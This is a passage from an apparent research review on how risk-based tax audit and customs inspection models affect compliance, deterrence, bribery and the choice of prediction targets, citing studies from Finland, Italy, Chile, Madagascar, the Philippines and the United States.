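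In Finland, even audits that found nothing seem to have raised reported profits. *How Do Firms Respond to Risk-based Tax Audits?* (Harju, Kotakorpi and colleagues, 2024) compared 19,425 audited firms with unaudited firms that had similar finances and histories. The audited firms' reported profits rose by 12 percent on average and stayed higher for five years. The rise was about 17.5 percent in firms where auditors found unpaid tax and 6.5 percent in firms where they found none. Auditors found nothing in 42 percent of audits.

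The Finnish auditors contact every firm, examine its accounts and discuss the findings with it, so even a compliant firm may learn something. But Harju and colleagues had no risk scores and do not claim that their estimates are strictly causal. Audited firms' profits tended to grow more slowly just before an audit, and matching may not have removed all of the recovery that would have happened without one. If so, both groups' figures are probably too high, and the difference between them is more reliable than either figure.

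Two earlier studies found that compliance fell after audits that found nothing wrong. Løyland and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Gemmell and Ratto, who followed British taxpayers after random audits. Those cleared by the audit complied less afterwards, while those with a detected error complied more. Beer and colleagues mention their own earlier research, in which self-employed Americans reported less after audits that failed to detect noncompliance.

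| Study | Selection | After an audit that found an error | After an audit that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebous and colleagues, Norway | Random | Claims fell by 12% the next year | No clear change |
| Mazzolini and colleagues, Italy | Risk-based | Reported income rose | No rise |
| Harju and colleagues, Finland | Risk-based | Profits rose by 17.5% | Profits rose by 6.5% |
| Gemmell and Ratto, Britain | Random | Compliance rose | Compliance fell |

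The Finnish data also show that some audited firms close before they file many more returns. Forced closures rose by 1.8 percentage points after audits, compared with a rate of 4.6 percent among similar unaudited firms. The entire increase came from firms with unpaid tax. Audits may not have caused all of it, because bankruptcy proceedings can prompt an audit. The later tax from surviving firms came to about €9,000 each over five years, on top of an average of €24,000 found in the audit. Relative to the amount found in the audit, the later tax was much smaller than in the American study.

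### Whether a higher hit rate improves later compliance

A higher hit rate can help even if audits that find nothing do no harm. Let h be the hit rate, R₁ the average later response when an audit finds an error, and R₀ the response when it does not. The average response per audit is

hR₁ + (1 − h)R₀.

Raising the hit rate by Δh therefore changes the average by Δh(R₁ − R₀). The average rises whenever people respond more to an audit that finds an error than to one that does not, as they did in all four studies in the table. With the Finnish figures, raising the hit rate from 60 to 80 percent would raise the average increase in profits from 13.1 to 15.3 percent. The gain is modest because the firms where auditors found nothing also responded. If they had not, the same change in the hit rate would have raised the average by a third.

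This assumes that the additional errors a better model finds come from people who respond to audits as strongly as the others. The Norwegian study supports that assumption for wage earners, but the Danish study suggests it can fail for the self-employed. Suppose 100 audits selected by one model find 50 honest mistakes averaging 10,000 kroner, and 100 selected by another find 70 cases of deliberate evasion averaging 15,000 kroner. The second model has a higher hit rate, and its audits recover 1.05 million kroner immediately, compared with 500,000 for the first. But if people respond as they did in Denmark, the first model's audits bring in another 1.7 million kroner over the next five years, while the second's bring in almost nothing more.

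The quality of the audit matters too. An audit can find nothing because the taxpayer is honest or because the auditor missed the evasion, and in the second case the taxpayer learns that hiding income works. A better selection model sends auditors to more evaders, so they catch more evaders but also miss more.

Suppose a random sample of 100 audited people includes 10 evaders, and a sample of 100 chosen by a model includes 50. Each evader the auditors catch reports €1,000 more income the next year, each one they miss reports €500 less, and honest people report the same amount as before. The table shows the total change in reported income if auditors miss 30 percent of evaders and if they miss 70 percent.

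| Share of evaders missed | Random selection | Model selection |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +€5,500 | +€27,500 |
| 70% | −€500 | −€2,500 |

The model raises the hit rate from 3 to 15 percent, and it increases both the benefit of thorough audits and the harm of superficial ones fivefold. An agency that uses a better model to send more cursory letters could therefore find more errors and still receive less accurate returns the next year.

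## Whether people who are not audited notice and adapt

In the example of groups H and L, evasion in L rises only if people there notice that the agency has moved its audits elsewhere, and nobody tells them. Several studies show that people report less when they know their risk of audit is low. It is much less clear whether they can learn their risk when a model chooses whom to audit.

### What people believe about their risk

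Evidence cited by Sandmo and by Beer and colleagues suggests that people overestimate their audit risk and often fail to recognise a mail audit as an audit. If people can overlook an audit, they are unlikely to notice that they are not being audited.

In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2023) sent letters with information about audits to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms in Uruguay, which together paid more than $200 million in tax a year. The information reduced evasion. The standard model predicts that firms told of a high audit probability will respond more than firms told of a low one, but the responses looked more like "probability neglect", in which the mention of audits causes fear and the stated probability makes little difference.

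If most taxpayers think like this, moving audits from L to H would change little in either group. That would undermine both Harcourt's argument and the argument for a rising audit schedule, because both depend on people responding to differences in audit probability. But the letters reminded firms that audits happen, so the experiment cannot show how a firm behaves once it is sure it won't be audited.

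Reminders of enforcement can also reduce compliance. In an experiment with 12,000 small businesses in Indonesia, Dong, Satyadini and Sinning (2025), in *Location Matters*, found that a letter warning of enforcement raised tax payments by about $2.75 per business per month. But in Jakarta, where compliance was already high, the letters reduced it, especially within 500 metres of a tax office. Businesses there may have expected closer attention than the letters implied, but this is a guess, because the experiment recorded filings and payments rather than beliefs.

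### Learning from audits that do not happen

People could still work out their risk from experience. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, use a standard formula for this kind of learning in a study of market inspections. A person starts with a belief equivalent to having seen α₀ inspections in α₀ + α₁ periods. After n more periods with Y inspections, the estimated risk is

(α₀ + Y) / (α₀ + α₁ + n).

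Suppose a taxpayer believes the yearly audit risk is 10 percent, as firmly as if they had seen two audits in 20 years. The agency then stops auditing the taxpayer's trade. After ten years without an audit, the taxpayer's estimate falls to 2/30, or 6.7 percent. The taxpayer has little reason to lower it faster, because even if the agency had kept auditing 2 percent of people each year, 82 percent would have gone ten years without an audit.

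A tax adviser can learn much faster. At the old rate, an adviser with 100 clients in the trade would expect about two audits a year, and the chance of seeing none would be 13 percent in one year and 0.2 percent over three years. After three years without an audit, the adviser can be fairly sure that something has changed and can tell all 100 clients.

In *Tax Compliance and the Role of Tax Consultants* (2021), Carfora, D'Agosto and Pisani of the Italian Revenue Agency studied whether tax consultants pass on what they learn from audits to their other clients. They used about 157,000 tax records from 2010 to 2013 for sole proprietors and self-employed people in one northern province, covering the clients of 2,648 consultants. They compared unaudited people whose consultant had an audited client with unaudited people whose consultant had none. Their preliminary findings support the idea that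 consultants pass on what they learn.

The evidence is weak because the agency did not choose whom to audit at random. The same statistical approach implies that an audit raised the audited people's own reported turnover by about 75 percent, which is implausibly large compared with the other estimates from Europe. Clients may also report more accurately if consultants tell them what auditors check, but may report less if they learn which returns the agency never selects.

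### When the threshold is public

For many years, Italy told small businesses exactly how to lower their audit risk. Under the sector studies, adopted in 1998, the authorities used a formula for each line of business to estimate how much revenue a firm should have. Just before filing season, the revenue agency gave firms software that calculated this "presumed revenue" from their own data. A firm that declared at least that amount was exempt from audits arising from the system.

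*Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022) examined more than 26 million of these files from 2007 to 2016. Many firms declared almost exactly their presumed revenue. This clustering, which economists call "bunching", was stronger where firms evaded more and had more to gain from evasion.

Some of these firms would have declared less if the thresholds had been secret, but others would have declared more and reduced their declarations to the threshold once they knew it was safe. Using a model of firms' choices, Di Gregorio and Paradisi estimated that average declared revenue was 6.3 to 7.7 percent higher than it would have been with secret thresholds. The model assumes that, when thresholds are secret, each firm expects the same audit risk around the threshold whatever it declares. The estimate therefore does not compare disclosure with a secret risk score under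 which firms expect evasion to make an audit more likely.

A reform that began in 2011 widened the difference in risk in the sectors it covered, as the agency gave firms above the threshold more protection from audits and promised more attention to those below. Firms on both sides moved closer to the threshold, so some of the newly protected firms reported less than they otherwise would have. Average reported profits in these sectors still rose by 16.2 percent over six years.

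Two other Italian studies also suggest that people respond when they know their audit risk has changed. Santoro and Fiorio (2011), in *Taxpayer Behavior When Audit Rules Are Known*, studied 23,000 manufacturing firms and found that they tended to report less when they knew their audit probability had fallen. Santoro (2017), in *Do small businesses respond to a change in tax audit rules?*, studied an arrangement that, until 2005, gave small businesses a particularly low chance of an audit if they adopted stricter accounting standards. After the government abolished it in 2006, reported profits and turnover rose among the businesses most likely to see the change as an increase in risk. This is close to the reverse of what happens in Harcourt's group L, except that these businesses knew the rule.

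In Spain, a special unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez explain in *The Efficiency Costs of Tax Enforcement* (2012) that these firms are audited more often and must supply more information. Their later study, *Under the Radar* (2018), found that firms cluster just below the threshold to avoid this scrutiny. The clustering is stronger in sectors where transactions leave a longer paper trail, which suggests that firms worry more about monitoring when there are records to check.

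Italian firms lowered their audit risk by reporting more revenue, while Spanish firms did so by reporting less. Only the Italian rule therefore gave firms that reported low revenue a reason to declare more.

Løyland and colleagues found no such clustering with the Norwegian risk score, which was built from about 50 characteristics. The number of people at each score changed smoothly across the audit cutoff. But 2014 was the first year the administration used the model, so taxpayers had not had time to learn from it. The result also rules out only people adjusting their scores precisely around the cutoff. If people gradually learned that unusual deductions attract audits and spread their claims over several years, no cluster would appear there.

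### Fish vendors who learned the inspectors' schedule

People can also work out a rule that nobody has published. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, every September while it reproduces. In 2015 the national fisheries service let Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak randomize where and how inspectors enforced the ban. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

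Vendors travel in groups and set up in different street markets on different days. The researchers assigned 83 of 106 groups to inspections. Inspectors visited 39 of the 83 on a regular timetable and the other 44 on varying days. Trained shoppers posing as ordinary customers then tried to buy hake.

Inspections on a regular timetable reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while unpredictable inspections reduced it by 19 points. Vendors facing a regular timetable tended to sell on the days and in the markets that inspectors did not visit. This finding is less certain because the service itself chose which market to inspect within each group.

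Vendors also learned how to pass an inspection. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the stall. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, which inspectors often let pass. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas used one of these tricks. Inspections reduced open sales of fresh hake by 18 points, but all hake sales fell by only 13 points, which was not statistically significant. A fisheries service that counted only the hake on display would have overestimated the effect of inspections.

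More frequent inspections may have helped vendors learn. Sales fell by 7 points where inspectors came twice a week and by 16 points where they came once, though this difference could be due to chance.

Vendors who were not inspected adapted too. In uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected one, 4 percent of vendors hid hake or pretended it was frozen, but none did so in markets further away. A few vendors in uninspected markets claimed to sell frozen fish in the first week of September and then stopped. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think these vendors had realised that inspectors were not coming.

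Like a regular inspection timetable, a risk score follows a fixed pattern, treating similar returns alike until the agency changes the model. But a fish vendor could see inspectors at work once or twice a week, while a taxpayer files once a year and cannot see who else gets a letter. A vendor may therefore learn more from a month of inspections than a shop owner learns from a decade of tax returns. The Chilean result applies better to importers who file many declarations a year, or to advisers with many clients.

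Unpredictable inspections are not always the best deterrent. In one model, an agency with very few inspectors deters more sales in the long run by concentrating them on one market, because spreading them out leaves the risk of inspection too low to deter sellers in any market. Tax agencies that audit 1 or 2 percent of returns could be in the same position.

### Cheating a human or a machine

Taxpayers may also behave differently if they know that a machine is checking them. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) tested this with 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany. Each student privately drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number on a computer. One winner per session received €15 times the number reported, so a student who drew a 2 could earn €30 honestly or up to €90 by lying. Unknown to the students, almost all the cards were 2s, so the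 researchers could tell who had lied.

The winner then faced a possible check. For a reported number r, the chance of a check was r/10. If the true number a was lower, the chance of a penalty after a check was (r − a)/r. The overall chance of a penalty was therefore

(r/10) × (r − a)/r = (r − a)/10,

or 10 percentage points for each number by which the student exaggerated. A student who turned a 2 into a 6 had a 40 percent chance of receiving only €15. The average payoff from doing so was still €60, twice the honest amount.

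A human drew the lots for some students and a computer drew them for others. The researchers explained the rules to about half of each group and hid them from the rest. The probabilities were always the same.

| Who checked | Rules | Honest | Lied, but not fully | Reported a 6 falsely | Average exaggeration by liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Explained | 52% | 35% | 13% | 2.3 |
| Machine | Explained | 51% | 39% | 10% | 2.4 |
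| Human | Hidden | 60% | 19% | 21% | 3.1 |
| Machine | Hidden | 42% | 11% | 47% | 3.7 |

Whether a person or a machine checked the students made no clear difference when they knew the rules. Liars exaggerated more when the rules were hidden, and most when the machine was checking. The share of students who lied did not differ significantly between the four groups. Protte and Mir Djawadi describe the result as a split between complete honesty and maximum lying. Small lies did become rare when the machine checked under hidden rules, but honesty did not become more common.

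People may feel less shame about lying to a machine and find it easier to excuse a lie when the rules are unclear. Hidden rules also remove a reason to lie only a little. Students who knew the rules could see that each extra number raised their risk, but the others could not know that a small lie was safer. If taxpayers respond in the same way, an agency that keeps its risk score secret may lose part of the benefit of a rising audit schedule, because people cannot respond to an increase in risk they do not know about.

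The experiment is a weak guide to how much this matters for taxes. Each group had only 38 to 48 students, and the main comparisons cover the 17 to 23 in each group who lied. The difference between the human and the machine under hidden rules was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), while the effect of hiding the machine's rules was much clearer. The "machine" was a simple lottery program rather than a trained model, and a person still looked at the winner's card. A penalized liar still went home with money, while a tax evader can end up worse off. Each student made only one decision, so nobody could learn the rule from experience.

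### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Tax agencies usually keep their selection rules secret so that people cannot avoid audits without complying. The Chilean experiment supports secrecy, but the Italian estimates suggest that disclosure can raise reported revenue. The results differ because Chilean vendors could avoid inspections by moving their illegal sales to another day, while Italian firms below the threshold had to declare more revenue to become safe. Those firms could instead try to lower the threshold by reporting smaller costs, but that would raise their taxable profit.

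An agency can publish a selection rule with less risk if the easiest way to avoid selection is to comply. Most machine-learned scores do not meet this condition, because they depend on many details that people can change without paying more tax. For example, if the Norwegian tax administration published how large a deduction must be before it scores the claim, some people could claim just below that amount under several types of deduction.

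Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a benefits agency confuses a claimant with someone of the same name who has a job. The model gives the claimant a high score, and the agency sends a letter asking for proof of income without saying why. The claimant sends bank statements, which do not address the supposed job, and the agency stops the benefit. The agency may then record the audit as successful and train the next model on it. If the letter had named the employer, the claimant could have pointed out the mistake immediately.

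The agency could name the employer without revealing how much each detail counts towards the score. Advisers who saw many such letters might eventually work out part of the rule, but letting people correct false information seems worth that risk. The agency could also audit some people at random, so that nobody who learned the rule could be sure of avoiding an audit.

### Measuring general deterrence when a model arrives

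None of these studies measured how unaudited people's compliance changed when an agency replaced its old selection method with a machine-learned model. Løyland and colleagues had data on such a model, but they studied its effect on individuals and mention general deterrence only as another factor that should influence the number of audits.

An agency cannot tell from its ordinary statistics whether people who are not audited have noticed and adapted. A better model raises the hit rate even if nobody changes their behaviour, and reported income rises and falls with the economy. The agency would need to introduce the model in randomly chosen regions first, then randomly audit people with low risk scores both there and in the remaining regions. If those people complied less where the model was in use, it would be evidence that they had noticed their lower risk of audit. Surveys could check whether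 their beliefs had changed as well. The study would have to run for several years, because people are slow to learn from not being audited.

The agency would need about 6,500 random audits in each set of regions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in noncompliance from 20 to 22 percent, and more if people in the same region tend to behave alike. That is a lot of face-to-face audits, but Norway did even more random audits by mail to train its model.

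## Customs: how traders and inspectors respond to risk targeting

Importers can learn faster than most taxpayers how an agency selects cases, because many importers file declarations all year. A declaration lists the goods with their value, weight, origin and tariff code, which determines the rate of duty. Customs software gives each declaration a risk score, and customs then releases the goods, checks the documents or inspects the shipment. Madagascar's customs service calls these the blue, yellow and red channels. Most customs offices inspect only about 1 to 5 percent of goods (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020, *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*).

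Brokers, who file declarations for importers, see even more cases. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) reports that the average broker at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, handled 173 declarations for 33 importers in half a year. If customs inspected 5 percent of shipments at random, such a broker would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of seeing no inspections in that time. Brokers, like tax advisers with many clients, can therefore notice a change in selection quickly.

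### Where Philippine imports went

The best evidence that traders move to less-checked routes comes from Yang's *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (2008). Around 1990 the Philippines paid private firms to inspect imports from nine Asian countries before shipment. Shipments with a declared value below $5,000 were exempt, so smugglers split large shipments or understated their value. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 in November. Yang used imports from other countries, which needed no such inspection, as a comparison group.

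| Share of imports by value | Nine countries, before | Nine countries, after | Other countries, before | Other countries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments of $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Shipments to export processing zones | 4.9% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 5.7% |

Goods bound for export processing zones, where licensed manufacturers can import materials duty-free, were exempt from the inspections. Local informants told Yang that some of these goods ended up on the domestic market. Yang weighted each type of goods by its earlier trade and estimated that the newly inspected shipments fell by 1.7 percent of imports from the nine countries, while shipments to the zones rose by 2.7 percent. Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance stayed the same.

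Some of the shift may have been legal, since a manufacturer could move into a zone. But the shift was larger for goods with higher tariffs, which suggests that importers wanted to avoid the duty as well as inspection delays.

Yang explains the shift with a simple model. An importer who owes duty D and evades a share s of it gains Ds − cs² − F, where F is the fixed cost of a smuggling method and c determines how fast the other costs rise as s increases. The most profitable share is D/(2c), which brings a gain of D²/(4c) − F.

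Suppose an importer owes $100,000 in duty. Splitting shipments has no fixed cost and c is $100,000, so the importer would evade 50 percent of the duty and gain $25,000. A zone costs $20,000 to set up, but c is only $62,500, so the importer would evade 80 percent and gain $20,000 after the setup cost. The importer therefore splits shipments. If new inspections double c for split shipments, the gain from splitting falls to $12,500, and the importer moves to the zone and evades 80 percent.

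An importer who owes $50,000 would lose money by using the zone, so he keeps splitting shipments and reduces his evasion from 25 to 12.5 percent. The same inspections therefore reduce the small importer's evasion but increase the large importer's. In the Philippine data, too, more trade moved to the zones for goods with large import volumes.

Yang estimates that the change left the government about $37 million worse off over 15 months. The government collected about $22 million more duty on the newly inspected shipments and saved some money on fees, but it lost $33 million on goods that moved to the zones and spent $28 million on extra inspections.

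This was the effect of extending an inspection programme, and the evidence on whole programmes is more favourable. Yang's *Integrity for Hire* (2008) found that countries that adopted preshipment inspection later collected much more import duty, while the growth of their other tax revenue hardly changed. But Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga's *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption* found that preshipment inspection reduced fraud in the Philippines, increased it in Argentina and had no significant effect in Indonesia.

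The Philippine limit was a fixed rule, not a machine-learned model, and importers could see exactly how to stay below it. A score that combines value, origin and the importer's history is harder to avoid by changing one detail. But if customs never inspects goods bound for a zone, the selective labels problem leaves the model with no record of fraud there, however much trade moves to it. Changing route can also cost too much. Businesses in Madagascar said that switching to another port or means of transport was usually too expensive to be worthwhile, according to Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020), in *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?*

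### What inspectors do with better information

That study is mainly about inspectors, who in Madagascar decide how closely to check a shipment and how much duty to add. Customs collects almost half of the country's tax revenue, and in most of the fraud it records, the declared value is too low.

A contractor called GasyNet gives every declaration a risk score. For about 5 percent of them, it also writes a report estimating the value of the goods. Importers in these cases declared values that were on average 37 percent below GasyNet's estimate. Because GasyNet chose the most suspicious cases, Chalendard and colleagues relied on differences between ports and months in how often declarations with the same risk score received a report.

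A GasyNet report made inspectors an estimated 21.7 percentage points more likely to record fraud, compared with about 3 percent among declarations without one. It also increased the tax collected by an estimated 5.2 percent, or about $441 per declaration, while a report cost about $250. But inspectors fell far short of using the reports fully. When an importer declared half the value GasyNet estimated, inspectors raised the declared value by about 22 percent if less than $10,000 of tax was at stake, but by only 10 percent if more was, although honest inspectors would have the most reason to act when the most tax is missing.

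Between October 2018 and February 2019, the researchers also ran a randomised trial on high-risk declarations. The customs service's risk analysts wrote detailed comments on some declarations, and on others inspectors saw a message that someone would review their work afterwards. Among declarations without a GasyNet report, the comments raised the share with recorded fraud by 3.1 percentage points, roughly doubling it, and increased the tax collected by 1 percent. Only comments that mentioned a price, a weight or an earlier transaction had this effect. The comments also made clearance 27 percent slower, and honest importers also waited longer.

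The message about a later review led inspectors to scan more shipments but not to find more fraud or collect more tax. This is weak evidence that monitoring fails, because only 196 of these declarations carried the message. The trial also took place during a presidential election, when inspectors may have expected new leadership. In an earlier survey, only 6 percent of inspectors thought the service punished unethical behaviour.

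The trial measured what inspectors did, and not whether importers declared more honestly afterwards.

### Why bribery weakens a better score

Suppose an importer hides $20,000 of duty and would owe the duty plus a $10,000 fine if an inspector reported the fraud. A better model raises the chance of an inspection from 10 to 50 percent. If inspectors find and report the fraud, the importer's expected gain drops from $17,000 to $5,000. If they find it but accept a $6,000 bribe to overlook it, the expected gain drops only from $19,400 to $17,000. The model then mainly benefits the inspectors, whose expected bribe income rises from $600 to $3,000.

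Madagascan inspectors keep 5 to 20 percent of the fines they issue, or at most $2,000 in this case. The importer would pay up to $30,000 to avoid a report, so both sides gain from any bribe between those amounts. The more duty is at stake, the easier it is to agree on a bribe. A clear warning from a model makes it easier for managers to see what an inspector ignored, but this matters only if they punish the inspector for it.

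A corrupt inspector can also use a high score to demand money from an honest importer by threatening to hold up the shipment. A false positive then makes the importer pay a bribe as well as lose time. Chalendard and colleagues could not measure such extortion, though some businesses complained that a few inspectors had used the trial to ask for more money.

Bribery can determine which inspector handles a declaration. At the port of Toamasina, software is supposed to assign declarations to inspectors at random. In *Corruption in Customs*, Chalendard and colleagues compared the actual pairings of brokers and inspectors with what chance would produce. They found that 10 percent of declarations went to an inspector who handled the broker's declarations suspiciously often. These declarations had a higher risk of evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and recorded fraud less often. Without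 the excess pairings, these declarations would have brought in an estimated 26 percent more tax, and the port as a whole 3 percent more. In any half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55 percent of the losses.

The researchers did not observe any bribes, but later events support their explanation. When the customs service handed the random assignment to an outside organisation, the suspicious pairings almost disappeared. After a few months, customs IT staff found a way to withhold some declarations from that organisation, and the pairings returned among the withheld declarations.

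Records like these would bias a model trained on them, because an inspector who takes a bribe to clear a fraudulent shipment also records it as legitimate. The brokers who bribe most reliably could then get low risk scores. Tax collected is also a poor measure of an inspector's honesty. The most corrupt inspectors at Toamasina collected more tax per declaration than the others because they had arranged to handle the most valuable shipments.

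### Why a model needs some unlikely cases

Even where inspectors are honest, the selective labels problem gets worse over time if customs inspects only the highest-scoring shipments. New importers appear, goods start to come from different countries, and fraud moves to types of shipment that the model has never selected.

Kim and colleagues tested a remedy on past declarations from three African countries. Customs there had inspected nearly all imports, so the researchers knew the result for almost every shipment and could simulate inspections over several years of trade. Each simulated week, a model selected a share of declarations to inspect, eventually 10 percent, and was trained only on those results. One version selected only the declarations with the highest scores. Others used a tenth of their inspections for declarations chosen at random or ones with uncertain predictions. At the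 10 percent rate, a week with 1,000 declarations would have 90 inspections of the highest-scoring declarations and 10 chosen in one of these other ways.

In one country, labelled T, inspecting only the highest-scoring cases recovered 16 percent of the revenue that a perfect choice of inspections would have recovered. Reserving a tenth of inspections for random cases raised this to 57 percent. The best method of choosing uncertain cases did only slightly better, at 58 percent. In the other two countries, random cases added only one or two percentage points.

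Over five years in country T, the version that inspected only the top-scoring declarations checked 1,392 importers, while the reserved inspections alone reached 8,744. One importer had filed 59 declarations in two and a half years, eight of them fraudulent, without being inspected in the replay. A reserved inspection then found a fraud by this importer, and the updated model caught later ones.

*Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise with a different model, added a fourth country and varied the share of random inspections. The table shows how much fraud each approach found in the last six months, as a percentage of the maximum that the same number of inspections could have found.

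| Country | Best share of random inspections | Top scores only | With the best share | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 10% | 10% | 45% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 26% | 30% | 10% |
| N | None | 87% | 87% | 10% |
| M | None | 96% | 96% | 2% |

By the end, inspecting only the shipments the model scored highest worked no better in country T than choosing at random. In N and M, where trade changed less, every random inspection was a worse use of staff than inspecting a top-scored shipment. The best share of random inspections is hard to know in advance. In country C, inspecting only top scores worked best until 2018 and then fell behind. The best share also depends on the model. With the model Kim and colleagues used, it was 30 percent in T and 1 percent in M.

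Mai and colleagues therefore designed a method that adjusts the share each week, based on recent results and how much new declarations differ from earlier ones. In country T, it recovered 13 percent of the available revenue from new importers, compared with 1 percent when only the top scores were selected. In country M, however, it found 87 percent of the possible fraud in the last six months, compared with 96 percent for top scores only.

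Tax agencies can keep learning by reserving some audits for random selection, but an agency can also do so without a separate reserve. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes choosing which claims to check by a weighted lottery, in which high scores make selection likely but even the lowest-scoring claim has some chance.

Like the Italian estimates by Battaglini and colleagues, these gains are only in detection. When past data are replayed, an importer caught in March still commits the same fraud in April. The data also come from years when customs inspected almost every shipment. Importers who knew that only one shipment in ten would be inspected would probably cheat more, and in different ways. Random inspections might deter them, but replaying old data cannot show whether they would. The replays also treat inspectors' findings as correct, which would be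 unwise at a port like Toamasina.

### Recent deployments

Customs services that introduced AI systems in 2025 or 2026 do not appear to have published evidence of how traders' behaviour changed afterwards. Their announcements cover new tools, faster screening and plans.

In August 2026 the White House named more than 40 countries with a heightened risk of illegal transshipment, the routing of goods through another country to hide their origin and avoid tariffs. Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026) describes an AI tool to combat transshipment as already in use, but Law360's *White House Aims Customs AI Tool At Chinese Tariff Evasion* reports that officials were still working on it. Transshipment already involves moving goods to a less-checked route. If enforcement concentrates on the named countries, traders will have a reason to use others, as Philippine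 importers did when they turned to the zones.

Lithuanian customs takes about 1,000 X-ray images of trucks and railway wagons a day and uses an AI system called DIRVA to flag anomalies in them. Analysts have at most 30 minutes to check a whole train, according to the WTO's *Smarter Screening*, so the system could help them find more smuggled goods. Finding more would not by itself show whether smugglers have changed how they pack or route their goods.

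In September 2026, the head of India's customs board called for more AI and less physical contact with trusted businesses, according to Prokerala's *AI, real-time analytics key to reducing Customs transaction costs* (2026). That would save honest firms time and money, but they would also learn that they face little risk of inspection.

Customs services have an advantage in measuring how traders respond, because the exporting country also records the same trade. Researchers treat gaps between the two records as a sign of evasion, and Chalendard and colleagues note that these gaps grow with tariff rates. After introducing a model, a service could check whether the gap widens for goods that the model rarely selects for inspection, compared with similar goods that it selects often. If it does, importers have probably noticed which goods are now less likely to be inspected.

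## What the model is told to predict, and who is audited as a result

An agency first has to decide what its model should predict. The model can predict whether a return contains an error, how much tax is missing, or how much tax an auditor will recover per hour of work. Models built for these targets can all be accurate and still lead to audits of different people.

Suppose a tax office can audit only ten of 20 returns. Ten come from low earners claiming a tax credit, each with a 60 percent chance of a $500 error. The other ten come from business owners, each with a 30 percent chance of a $20,000 error.

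| Prediction target | Returns audited | Expected errors found | Expected tax found | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | Ten credit claimants | 6 | $3,000 | 40% |
| Size of the error | Ten business owners | 3 | $60,000 | 70% |

Auditing the business owners brings in 20 times as much money, but an office that judges itself by its hit rate would audit the claimants.

Accounting for staff time can reverse the order again. If checking a credit claim by mail takes one hour and finds $300 on average, while auditing a business owner's books takes 25 hours and finds $6,000, the mail audit finds more per hour ($300 compared with $240). An office with 250 hours and plenty of both kinds of return would find $75,000 through 250 mail audits or $60,000 through ten business audits. The business audits would rank first only if each took less than 20 hours.

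### Whether there is an error, or how large it is

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) compared these targets using about 72,000 random audits of American returns from 2010 to 2014, which avoid the selective labels problem. The researchers trained models on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. Each model selected the 0.644 percent of taxpayers it ranked highest, matching the average audit rate in those years. The models that predicted whether a return contained an error counted any understatement of tax above $200 as an error.

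| Model | Target | Tax found per year | No-change rate | Cost of auditors' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Presence | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Presence | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | Size | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
| Perfect knowledge of every error | Size | $29.4 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

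The random forest trained to predict whether tax was underreported was much better at avoiding no-change audits than linear discriminant analysis, an older method similar to the one behind the IRS's DIF score, but it found only half as much tax. It selected people with lower-middle and middle incomes almost exclusively, and nobody in the top fifth. Training the same kind of model to predict how much tax was underreported moved audits to high earners and more than tripled the tax found, but the no-change rate rose from 3.5 to 23.3 percent.

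The random audits showed that high earners understate their tax more often than low earners, but a model that looks for errors passes over high earners because errors on low earners' returns are easier to predict. Some low earners' returns get a predicted probability of error close to 100%, while a high earner's return gets a lower one. With so few audits available, the near-certain cases fill the list. Even the model that predicts the size of errors probably underestimates how much tax high earners understate, because random audits miss some of their evasion.

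Black and colleagues also tried to correct the presence model with fairness constraints across ten income groups. Requiring equal audit rates in every group reduced the tax found to $2.75 billion and raised the no-change rate to 8 percent. The tax found fell to $0.69 billion when people with errors had to face the same chance of an audit whatever their income, and to $0.53 billion when the same had to hold for people without errors as well. The models did not fully meet these constraints, because the researchers imposed them during training, before cutting the list to the 0.644 percent with the highest scores.

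A simpler rule, that the audit rate must never fall as income rises, reduced revenue by only about $50 million. But the resulting audit rates satisfied the rule only minimally, because they were the same for everyone from the fourth income group upwards. Changing the prediction target shifted audits towards high earners far more, and it raised revenue.

### Counting the auditors' time

The size model's audits cost about six times as much as the presence model's and found about $20 for each dollar of auditors' time, compared with about $38. An agency short of staff may therefore prefer to rank returns by expected yield per dollar.

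Black and colleagues simulated audit selection on a budget of $125 million, using a ranking that took audit costs into account. An audit in the top tenth of incomes could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, so the ranking selected almost only low earners, whether the model predicted the presence of an error or its size. When the model predicted size, the selected audits found $21.1 billion. Spending the same budget on the returns with the largest predicted errors, regardless of cost, found only $2.2 billion.

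This is a serious argument for cheap audits, but the $21.1 billion is probably too high. The simulation combines the errors found by thorough random audits with the cost of ordinary audits, many of which are done by mail. A letter about one credit will not find everything a line-by-line check would. The costs also leave out overheads and appeals. Boning and colleagues, who counted overheads and later tax payments, found a higher return per dollar from auditing high earners.

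Mail audits of low earners are also cheap partly because the IRS treats silence as noncompliance, which takes very little staff time.

### How researchers estimated audit rates by race

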